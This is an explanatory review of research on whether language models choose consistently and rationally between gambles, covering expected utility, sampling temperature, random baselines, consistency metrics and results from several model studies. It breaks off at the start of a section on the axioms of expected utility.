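# Whether language models make reliable, consistent choices under uncertainty

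## What consistent, calibrated and non-random choice means

Choice under uncertainty is choice among options whose results the chooser cannot know in advance, such as whether to buy a share, carry an umbrella or order a medical test. Philosophers and economists have argued for nearly three centuries about how people should make such choices. In the 2020s researchers began asking the same questions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people were delegating decisions to them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point to models that negotiate on a client's behalf, summarise the information behind lending decisions and advise households on saving. Anyone who delegates such a decision would want to know whether the model would make the same choice if it were asked again or if the options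 were listed in a different order.

Chance can affect both the outcome of a choice and the choice itself. When a model bets on a coin toss, the outcome is uncertain because the coin has not yet landed. The model's answer may also vary, so that it bets the first time it is asked and declines the second. A model can give the same answer every time about an uncertain outcome, and it can give different answers to a question with no uncertainty, such as which of two sums is larger.

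### Gambles and what they are worth

A gamble is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. Its expected value is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738, in which a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. Its expected value is 0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 10,000 ducats, which is 1,000 more than the ticket costs. Bernoulli thought that buying the ticket was wise for a rich man but not for a pauper.

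Expected utility explains how both men can be right. It is the same kind of average, taken over how much the chooser values each outcome. If $P(o)$ is the probability of an outcome and $U(o)$ its value to the chooser, then

$$EU = \sum_o P(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that utility is the square root of total wealth, so that each extra ducat matters a little less than the one before. A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if he keeps it. If he buys the ticket, he ends with either 20,000 ducats or nothing, and his average utility is 70.7 (the average of 141.4 and 0), so he should refuse. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he refuses. If he buys, he ends with either 991,000 or 1,011,000 ducats, and his average utility is about 1,000.5, so he should buy. Both men maximize expected utility with the same utility function, and they choose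 differently only because their wealth differs. Turning down the higher expected value, which economists call risk aversion, is therefore not a sign of inconsistency.

This makes a chooser hard to test, as a second example from the same entry shows. The probability of rain is 0.6. A walker most prefers to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and least prefers to get wet. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. A researcher who knows only how a chooser ranks the outcomes therefore cannot call either decision a mistake. Unless one option is plainly worse in every respect, a single choice between gambles proves very little, and the evidence has to come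 from comparing many choices.

A language model that systematically departs from expected utility theory is not necessarily irrational, because philosophers dispute whether the theory covers all rational preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion among four challenges to that claim of full coverage.

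### How a model arrives at a choice

A language model reads a question as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with score $s_i$,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature because of a formal analogy with statistical mechanics (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026). Software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. This is called sampling. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

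If a question ends with an instruction to reply A or B, and every other token scores too low to matter, the chance of drawing A depends only on the gap between the scores for A and B, divided by the temperature. The table gives this chance for a clear gap and for a near tie.

| Temperature | Chance of A with scores 2 and 1 | Chance of A with scores 2 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 73% |
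| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 62% | 51% |

As the temperature falls towards 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, however small its lead, so both columns go to 100%. A researcher who runs every test at temperature 0 will get steady answers but won't see how close each choice was. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes about equally likely and the output turns to noise. Even at ordinary settings, real models do not always choose one of the options offered. When Buchanan and Foster asked for a one-letter answer at temperature 1, Llama 3.1 70B put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the letters offered.

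*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes temperature from a chooser's sensitivity, which is how strongly it responds to differences in value. An engineer sets the temperature, but a researcher has to estimate sensitivity from the choices.

The two-score picture fits a model that must answer in one token. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. It picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and one early pick can lead it to a different conclusion. Its choice probability, the chance that it picks a given option, therefore depends on all the texts it might have written. The practical way to estimate this probability is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model picks that option.

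Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make repeated runs identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a Qwen3 model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 about the physicist Richard Feynman and gave 80 different answers. The answers first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 runs went on to place Feynman's birth in Queens and eight in New York City. The differences came from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added, and on a shared server that order changes with the number of requests in progress. When the company's engineers kept that order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. Rounding errors are tiny, so they should change the next token only when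 the top scores are almost equal, but in a long answer one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

Many current models do not let the user set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the manual for a web-programming toolkit, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward return an error if a programmer tries. Gemini ignores the setting without notice, and so does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. A study that reports "temperature 0" for Gemini, or for DeepSeek when reasoning, may therefore have run at a different temperature.

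### Preferences behind variable answers

If the answers vary, in what sense can a model have a preference? Economists met the same problem in people, and a standard reply is the random utility model. Each option has a fixed value $v_i$ plus a random amount of noise $\varepsilon_i$, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

$$U_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

If each option has a fixed value plus random noise, the option with the higher fixed value is chosen more than half the time, and more often still as the gap widens. With one particular noise distribution, this model gives exactly the softmax formula, so Buchanan and Foster can apply it to language models. "Prefers A to B" can then mean that the language model picks A in more than half of the runs.

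Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who violates it can, in theory, lose money without limit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. They end up with B again and less money, and the same trades can be repeated.

Noise can make a model with transitive preferences appear to have cyclic ones. For example, if a model picks A over B in 60% of runs and B over C in 60%, softmax implies that it picks A over C in 69%. These preferences are transitive, but a researcher who asks each question once will see a cycle about 22% of the time, compared with 25% if the choices were coin tosses. One round of questions is therefore barely enough to distinguish transitive preferences from random choice. Researchers can address this by repeating each question and comparing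 the majority choices.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a stricter condition, which requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. If a model picks A twice as often as B, and a new option C then attracts 10% of the choices, A should fall to 60% and B to 30%. Softmax guarantees this if the scores of A and B stay the same, because the ratio of their probabilities depends only on those scores. But a language model computes its scores from the whole prompt, so adding C to the prompt can change the scores of A and B.

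Sensible choosers can break this rule too. Someone might be equally likely to choose A or B, and then be offered an exact copy of B as well. Choosing A 50% of the time and each version of B 25% of the time seems reasonable, yet it changes the odds of A against the original B from even to two to one. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the others. Nobody who likes return and dislikes risk would choose it, so it is hard to see why adding it should change the odds between the other two.

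### Five properties that come apart

Calling a model "consistent" or "reliable" may mean that it gives the same answer each time, that irrelevant changes don't change its answer, that its preferences don't contradict each other, that it is calibrated, or that it is right. A model can have any one of these properties and lack others.

A program that always picks the first option gives the same answer each time it gets the same question, but it gives the opposite answer when the two options are swapped, so it fails the second test completely. This is an order effect, a change in choice caused only by an option's position or label. A framing effect is a change caused only by how an option is described, for instance as a loss instead of a gain. Buchanan and Foster found behavior close to this program's in real models. They offered twelve models two identical portfolios labeled A and B, and scored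 each model from 0, for always choosing the same label, to 1, for an even split. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 and GPT-4o 0.009, while the highest score was 0.836, from Llama 3.1 8B. The bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it starts to matter when two options differ and are close in value.

A program that always picks the first option can appear rational. If the questions list A before B, B before C, and A before C, its choices are transitive. But if the last question lists C before A, the program picks C over A, and its choices form a cycle. A transitivity test that never varies the order of the options may therefore measure the effect of that order rather than preferences.

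A model can also be consistent between runs without being accurate. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) measured consistency by how little a model's accuracy varied from run to run, so a model that got every question wrong every time would score perfectly. Every model tested scored perfectly at temperature 0.

Preferences can be consistent and still be for the wrong things. A chooser who always takes the smaller of two sums of money has transitive preferences and makes the same choice whichever sum is listed first. Beliefs can likewise be coherent, meaning that the stated probabilities obey the laws of probability, and still be inaccurate. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 95% chance of rain and a 5% chance of none every morning is coherent but wrong nearly every day. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility while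 both its beliefs and its values are terrible.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out true, so about 70% of the statements it gives 70% are true. Andrews notes that a calibrated model can still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster states 60% for rain and 50% for no rain on half of all days, and 40% for rain and 50% for no rain on the other half. It rains on 60% of the first group of days and 40% of the second. The 60% statements come true 60% of the time and the 40% statements 40% of the time. The 50% statements come true on 40% of days in the first group and 60% in the second, which is half of all days. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the two figures add up to 110% on days in the first group and 90% on days in the second. Anyone who can bet against both figures at once can exploit the mismatch.

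A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated and coherent, but their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Being right is the hardest of the five to define. On a factual question it means giving the true answer, and a model can do that in most runs but fail in others. The outcome of a gamble is a poor guide to whether the choice was right, since someone can take a good bet and lose. Buchanan and Foster argue that when options trade return against risk, no choice is correct in the abstract, because the right choice depends on preference. Researchers can mark such choices right or wrong only if they first supply a goal, such as the highest expected value, or include an option that nobody should want.

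### When variation is no fault

Under expected utility theory, a chooser should take the best option, or any one of the best if several tie. If options A and B are equally good, they should receive equal scores, and softmax then gives each the same probability at every temperature above zero. A model that picks each option in half its runs therefore behaves as the random utility model predicts, and an even split gets the top score on Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios. A model that picks A every time is more repeatable, but it has a bias.

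A model may split its choices evenly between two options because it is indifferent between them or because it is choosing at random, regardless of what they are. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by improving one option and asking again. An indifferent model will now choose the improved option more often, while a model choosing at random will still choose each option 50% of the time.

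## Comparing a model's choices with random choice

The random baseline is the score someone would get by tossing a coin to choose between two gambles. Without it, a model's score of 60% for picking the better gamble is hard to judge. Researchers use the baseline to check that a model's answers depend on the question at all.

On a question with $m$ options and one right answer, a random chooser is right with probability $1/m$, so the baseline is 50% for two options and 33% for three. The baseline also depends on the scoring rule. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark for models that handle both images and text, counts a multiple-choice question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the options. With $m$ options there are $m$ rotations, so the baseline is $(1/m)^m$, which for four options is 0.4% instead of 25%.

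The baseline is an average, and individual random choosers can score above or below it. If a random chooser has probability $p$ of answering each of $n$ questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On 100 two-option questions this is 5 percentage points, and about 96% of random choosers score between 40% and 60%.

A researcher who tries many models or prompts and reports only the best result is more likely to get a high score by luck. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) calculates this effect for a test of 273 two-option questions. One random guesser has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%, but the best of ten has a 37% chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the best of several prompts with the best of equally many random guessers. With ten prompts and 100 two-option questions,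 this raises the baseline from 50% to 57.5%. When they tried up to 200 prompts on each of six small models, more than 20% of the results that beat the ordinary baseline failed to beat the stronger one.

### An early betting study

*Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2022) tested four language models on bets before chatbots were common. The models were BERT, which Google had built into its search engine, and three successors, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird. Each model scored every possible answer instead of writing a reply, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its choice. The answers did not vary between runs, although the outcomes of the bets were uncertain.

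In a typical question, the bettor would win a car if a coin came up heads and lose a pen if it came up tails. The model could bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Other questions used dice (even or odd) or cards (red or black), always with two equally likely results. Each question paired a valuable item with a cheap one.

To determine the right answers, Tang and Kejriwal assumed that the bettor also stakes some money and gets it back only if the chosen outcome occurs. Suppose the car is worth \$1,000, the pen \$10 and the stake \$100. The expected gain is 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = \$450 from betting on the car, −\$55 from betting on the side that loses the pen, and 0 from not betting. If the bettor can instead win the pen or lose the car, the two bets are worth −\$45 and −\$550, so it is best not to bet. The questions never mentioned the stake, which is a weakness because a reader who thought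 betting was free could sensibly bet on winning the pen and be marked wrong.

The simplest of the four scoring methods compared the model's top choice with the best of the three options, so random choice would be correct 33% of the time. The other three methods let the model select every option that scored above a threshold. This allows eight possible selections, including none and all, and a random chooser picks each equally often.

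| Scoring rule | What counts as right | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The top-scoring option is the best one | 33% |
| Strict | The model selects the best option and nothing else | 12.5% |
| Positive gain | The selection has a positive expected gain | 25% |
| Non-negative gain | The selection has an expected gain of zero or more | 25% |

Without training on bets, the models scored between 25% and 52% under the standard rule. These scores suggest fixed habits, although Kejriwal later wrote in The Conversation that such models "behave randomly" when they face bets. The best answer was to bet on the first result in a quarter of the questions, to bet on the second in another quarter, and not to bet in the remaining half. A program that always bet on the first result would therefore score exactly 25%, and one that never bet would score exactly 50%. Nine of the 24 scores that Tang and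 Kejriwal reported were exactly 25% or 50%. On a test of 100 questions, as each of these was, a random chooser would get one of those two scores less than 2% of the time.

Their significance tests compared each score with 33%. On 100 questions, a score of 50% is far enough above 33% to be highly significant, so a program that never bet would pass the test without reading the question.

Tang and Kejriwal then trained the models on example bets and tested them on new ones. The models trained on coin bets performed nearly perfectly on new bets of the same form, but their performance fell by more than 25% on average when the form changed.

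| Model | Coins | Cards | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| RoBERTa | 97% | 72% | 42% |
| DeBERTa | 97% | 95% | 67% |
| BigBird | 100% | 59% | 97% |

BigBird lost 41 points, which should not have happened if it had learned to compare expected gains, because red or black is mathematically the same bet as heads or tails. Most scores were still well above 33%, but Tang and Kejriwal found that the models did better on questions where the right answer was not to bet. They suspected that a model could recognise this type of question and give its fixed answer. A model that did this and bet on heads in every other question would score 75%.

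### Later models on similar bets

Tang and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*, put similar coin bets to an early ChatGPT. It advised against a bet that could win a watch or lose an egg, on the grounds that the bettor would break even. With \$100 and \$1 in place of the watch and the egg, it correctly calculated an expected gain of \$49.50. It also chose correctly when told that the bettor preferred watches to eggs. Its error apparently came from difficulty valuing the items, although a single answer to each question is weak evidence.

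Stronger models now handle simple gambles well enough that doing better than random choice on them is no longer much of an achievement. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Five of them (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) gambled in 94.3–99.9% of trials when the gamble had the higher expected value, and in 0.2–10.0% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (83.5% and 10.8%) and Llama 3.1 70B (73.0% and 21.2%) followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o-mini gambled in 53.6% of trials when the gamble had the lower expected value.

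### What a coin-flipper scores on consistency tests

Many studies of choice use questions with no right answers, so they measure consistency instead. A chooser that picks between any two options by coin flip scores surprisingly high on three common measures of consistency.

If the coin-flipper chooses once between A and B, once between B and C, and once between A and C, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. Two of them are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. The other six are transitive. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) scores models by the share of such triples that are transitive, so a coin-flipper would score 75% on average. A coin-flipper is much less likely to avoid every cycle when there are more options, doing so 37.5% of the time with four options and 0.24% of the time with seven.

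The second measure is decisiveness. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models each question ten times and took the share of the more common answer, averaged over questions. A coin-flipper might seem certain to score 0.5, but ten tosses give an exact five–five split only 24.6% of the time. A six–four split in either direction has a probability of 41.0%, seven–three 23.4%, eight–two 8.8%, nine–one 2.0% and ten–nil 0.2%. The expected score is

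$$0.5(0.246)+0.6(0.410)+0.7(0.234)+0.8(0.088)+0.9(0.020)+1.0(0.002)\approx 0.62$$

Averaging over more questions does not lower the score expected from random choice, because every question has the same upward bias. A model that scores 0.70 is only a fifth of the way from random choice to complete consistency.

Order consistency is the third measure. Ge and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and subtracted the gap between the two choice rates from 1. If a model picks a gamble in 70% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by 1.76 heads on average, a gap of about 0.18, so the coin-flipper scores about 0.82. It also scores about 0.82 on their measure of framing effects, and 0.74 on their comparison of three prompts, which uses the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

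Both scores depend on how often the researcher repeats the question.

| Runs per question and order | Coin-flipper's decisiveness | Coin-flipper's order consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

With more runs, a coin-flipper's decisiveness falls towards 0.5, but its order consistency rises towards 1. It ignores the order of the options, so only sampling noise keeps its order consistency below 1. High order consistency is therefore no evidence against random choice, and it should be read together with decisiveness. The reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study did well on both.

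Researchers can also measure the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test that compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, where any difference must be noise. To test for order effects, a researcher would collect two samples of answers with the options in the same order, measure the difference between them, and check whether reversing the options produces a larger difference.

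### How many answers are enough

Suppose a model picks gamble A in eight of ten runs. Ten flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 10.9% of the time. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so eight out of ten is not enough. The model would have to pick the same gamble at least nine times, which would happen by chance 2.1% of the time.

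A confidence interval gives the range of choice probabilities that fit the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual 95% interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If a model picks the same option in eight out of ten runs, this interval is 55% to 105%, which wrongly excludes 50% and includes impossible values above 100%. For ten out of ten, the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though ten runs are too few to rule out lower probabilities.

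*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for small samples and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson interval. If a model chooses an option in eight of ten runs, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%. If it chooses the option in all ten, the interval is 72% to 100%. Small preferences take far more runs to detect. A researcher needs about 190 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% choice probability from a coin toss.

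A statistically significant result shows only that a model is probably not choosing at random. If a model picks the better option in 5,200 of 10,000 independent trials, it is very unlikely to be choosing at random, but it still picks the worse option 48% of the time. Reliability needs a higher standard, such as choosing the same option at least 90% of the time. Six identical answers in a row are enough to reject random choice between two options, but it takes 29 to show with 95% confidence that a model gives that answer more than 90% of the time.

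### Answers that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each answer is independent of the others. That is reasonable for separate runs of one question if the researcher wants to know how the model answers that question, but not if the researcher wants to know how it handles gambles in general. Running 50 gambles ten times each produces 500 answers, but if the model always gives the same answer to the same gamble, the last nine runs of each gamble add no information about how it handles gambles in general.

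*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a standard correction from survey research. The design effect is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of answers per question and $\rho$ measures how alike those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. The 500 identical-within-question answers have a design effect of 10 and are worth 50. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts had a $\rho$ of only 0.171 but were worth about 1,716 independent ones. The study's original confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

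Repeating questions still reduces the variance of the overall score. In an example by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so only more questions can reduce it. Setting the temperature to 0 can increase this remaining variance, because pushing every choice probability to 0% or 100% exaggerates the differences between questions. In another of Miller's examples, doing so triples it.

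Marks and Vollberg simulated 30 participants for each model, but all 30 are runs of the same trained network, so they are not independent as 30 people would be. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating such runs like different people makes the sample look larger than it is. Thirty runs of GPT-5.2 can show how consistent its choices are on those gambles, but they provide little evidence about language models in general.

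### Stronger comparisons than a coin

A chooser that follows a simple rule can beat random choice without comparing the gambles, as the betting study showed. The table gives the expected scores of four simple choosers on Ge and colleagues' measures, with ten runs in each order.

| Chooser | Decisiveness | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Always picks the first option | 1.00 | 0.00 |
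| Always picks the safe option | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Picks its favourite in 80% of runs | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The rule of always picking the first option is worth testing because models tend towards it. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as lists of options grew longer, models increasingly favoured the early ones, even when the numbering was reversed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options, X and Y, that rewarded them equally often. They almost always began with X, and at low-randomness settings they tended to stick with one option. Models can also favour a colour. In a betting task with red and blue boxes, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Gemini strongly favoured red and DeepSeek favoured blue about as strongly.

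Always taking the safe option is harder to detect, because it gets perfect scores for decisiveness and order consistency. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and o3 chose the risk-free option every time when three options had the same expected value. That is a sensible way to break a tie, but it doesn't show whether the models would give up safety for a good enough gamble. To find out, a test has to include some gambles that are clearly better than the sure sum and some that are clearly worse. With equal numbers of each, always playing safe agrees with expected value half the time. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble in 31.9% of trials when it was better and 22.8% when it was worse. That is about 55% agreement, barely above the 50% that a program would get by never gambling.

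Always maximising expected value gives the highest possible score when the task sets that goal, as Tang and Kejriwal's bets did. When the task doesn't set that goal, a lower expected value may only reflect risk aversion. Most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's study chose a sure sum over a gamble with the same expected value, which doesn't lower the average payoff.

For a model that is clearly not random, the most useful comparison is often a chooser with a stable but noisy preference, as in the random utility model. Suppose this chooser picks its favourite in 80% of runs, whatever order the options appear in. If a researcher asks once in each order, the two answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that also picks its favourite 80% of the time and has a 68% match rate therefore shows no sign of an order effect, even though it contradicts itself on almost a third of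 questions. A much lower match rate would suggest an order effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings, to test whether noise alone explains a model's cycles.

A random chooser can pass some consistency tests. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied three tests to models' choice probabilities. A model passes the weakest test if there is a ranking of the options that it follows at least half the time on every pair. A chooser that picks each option in a pair with probability one half passes, because every ranking meets this condition. It also passes the test of whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, because drawing a new ranking at random for each choice would produce the same probabilities. It fails only the third test, which requires the model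 to follow one ranking at least 90% of the time. Budget tests have a similar weakness, since random allocations often break no rule when the budget lines seldom cross.

Averaging can hide an order effect in the same way. A program that always picks the first option chooses a given option 100% of the time when it is listed first and 0% of the time when it is listed second. Averaged over both orders, its choice probability is one half on every pair, so it passes the same two tests as the coin-flipper.

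## Experiments with choices between gambles

A model that clearly does better than random choice may still choose for poor reasons. Its choices should depend on the payoffs and the odds, not on the order of the options or the wording of the instructions. Experiments with gambles vary one of these features at a time to find out which ones change the choice.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

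Ge and colleagues presented the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial products, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other 13 were open models, which anyone can download. Every question came from one of three pairs.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of \$100 | 34% chance of \$96 | \$33.00 | \$32.64 |
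| 2 | 80% chance of \$5,000 | \$3,500 for certain | \$4,000 | \$3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of \$7 | 20% chance of \$4 | \$0.70 | \$0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which every gain became a loss of the same size. Maximising expected value means choosing A, A and B for gains, and B, B and A for losses.

Ge and colleagues either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. They gave the options in both orders and asked for a letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions, which each model answered ten times at temperature 1, so both the outcomes and the answers could vary. Each person answered six of the questions.

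Let $p(x)$ be the share of runs in which a model picks option A on question $x$, and let $X$ be the set of questions. Decisiveness is the average share of the more common answer:

$$D = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}$$

Order consistency and prompt consistency share one formula. If $S(x)$ is the set of versions of a question, meaning the two orders or the three instructions about explaining, then

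$$C = 1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(\max_{x'\in S(x)}p(x')-\min_{x'\in S(x)}p(x')\Big)$$

Frame consistency compares the gain and loss versions:

$$F = 1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big|\,p_{\text{gain}}(x)-(1-p_{\text{loss}}(x))\,\big|$$

A coin-flipper does well on all of these measures except decisiveness, as the previous section showed. Frame consistency also doesn't measure a framing effect in the strict sense, because a chance of losing \$5,000 is a different problem from a chance of winning it. Its formula gives a model a higher score for switching options when gains become losses, but some sensible choosers don't switch. On the second pair, three steady choosers would score as follows.

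| Chooser | Gains | Losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | Gambles | Takes the sure loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | Takes the sure gain | Gambles | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Takes the sure gain | Takes the sure loss | 0 |

Someone who always avoids risk can satisfy expected utility theory and still score 0. A low score could therefore reflect either consistent caution or confusion.

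### Two kinds of model

The commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conversational models, which are built to reply directly, were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' choice rates correlated above 0.8 within each group and typically at 0.6 or lower across the groups.

Ge and colleagues also compared every model with the expected-value maximiser. The correlation was 0.86 to 1 for the reasoning models, below 0.5 for the conversational models, and 0.14 for people. No commercial model closely resembled people; the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with them.

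A model that picked the better gamble in 55% of runs on every question would have a correlation of 1 with the maximiser, apart from sampling noise, even though its choices would be close to random. To guard against this, Ge and colleagues also measured the average squared gap between choice rates, which usually led to the same conclusions. Both measures count a mistake that costs 36 cents on the first pair as heavily as one that costs \$500 on the second. The figure for people is low partly by design, because the three pairs resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value.

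The order of the options had almost no effect on the reasoning models, and it made little difference whether the gamble was framed as gains or losses or whether the model was asked for an explanation. All three factors strongly affected the conversational models. People were less decisive than any of the commercial models, but that comparison is weak because the human figures pool 360 individuals. A 60–40 split may come from people who each choose consistently but disagree with one another.

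Asking for one sentence of explanation usually moved conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from expected value with either request. Models were asked to reply with a letter plus an explanation. If a model wrote the letter first, its explanation could not have guided the choice. Ge and colleagues did not compare explaining before choosing with explaining afterwards.

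### Stated odds and lists of past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues looked for a similar difference in models and called it the description-history gap. Instead of "70% chance of \$100", the model might see a list of 20 payoffs, 14 of them \$100 and six of them \$0. The model only reads this list, whereas in the learning tasks covered in a later section, it receives payoffs by making choices.

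When models saw histories of outcomes instead of stated odds, every commercial model's choices became less like expected-value maximisation and more like human choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a lot, so reasoning alone does not remove the difference between the two formats. People's choices, by contrast, moved closer to expected-value maximisation.

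Some change would be reasonable, because a short history can misrepresent the odds. In the first pair, option A has the higher expected value, but if the two lists of 20 payoffs are drawn independently, B will have the higher average about 46% of the time. Even a model that averaged both lists correctly would then switch to B. But the reasoning models saw the same lists and stayed close to expected value, so unrepresentative samples probably don't explain most of the conversational models' shift. A more likely explanation is that a model has to count and average the payoffs before it can compare the gambles, which is hard to do in an immediate answer. The models did not run out of room for the lists, since 100 payoffs take up a tiny part of the text they can handle, and many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

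### Why reasoning models choose differently

Commercial reasoning and conversational models differ in many ways, most of them secret, so Ge and colleagues compared open models that came in two versions: Qwen2.5-7B with and without extra mathematical training, Qwen3-30B in "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, and Olmo-3-7B in "Instruct" and "Think" versions. In each family, the version trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the reasoning group and the other into the conversational group. When the questions stated the odds, correlations between the open reasoning models were at least 0.98. Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training is a key cause of the difference between the groups.

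The Olmo models complicate this conclusion. Their developers released copies from several stages of training, and Ge and colleagues found that the two later stages made no systematic difference. That leaves the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, as the possible source of the difference between the groups. But the developers built the Instruct version from a copy of the Think version that had already been through that stage. The Instruct version had therefore received much of the reasoning training, but after more training on another kind of answer, it still ended up in the conversational group.

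Training also changes how much a model writes before it chooses, and the paired comparison cannot separate the effect of that writing from the other effects of training. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B allow a better test, because a user can switch their reasoning on or off without changing the trained network. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested both settings with choices such as \$50 for certain or a 40% chance of about \$138. With reasoning on, the models switched sharply to the gamble once its expected value exceeded the sure sum, but with reasoning off, their choices often hardly depended on expected value. Since the training was identical, working through the problem must have made much of the difference.

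### Testing the axioms of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. The conditions are completeness, which requires a preference or a tie between any two options; transitivity, which the first section explained; continuity; and independence.

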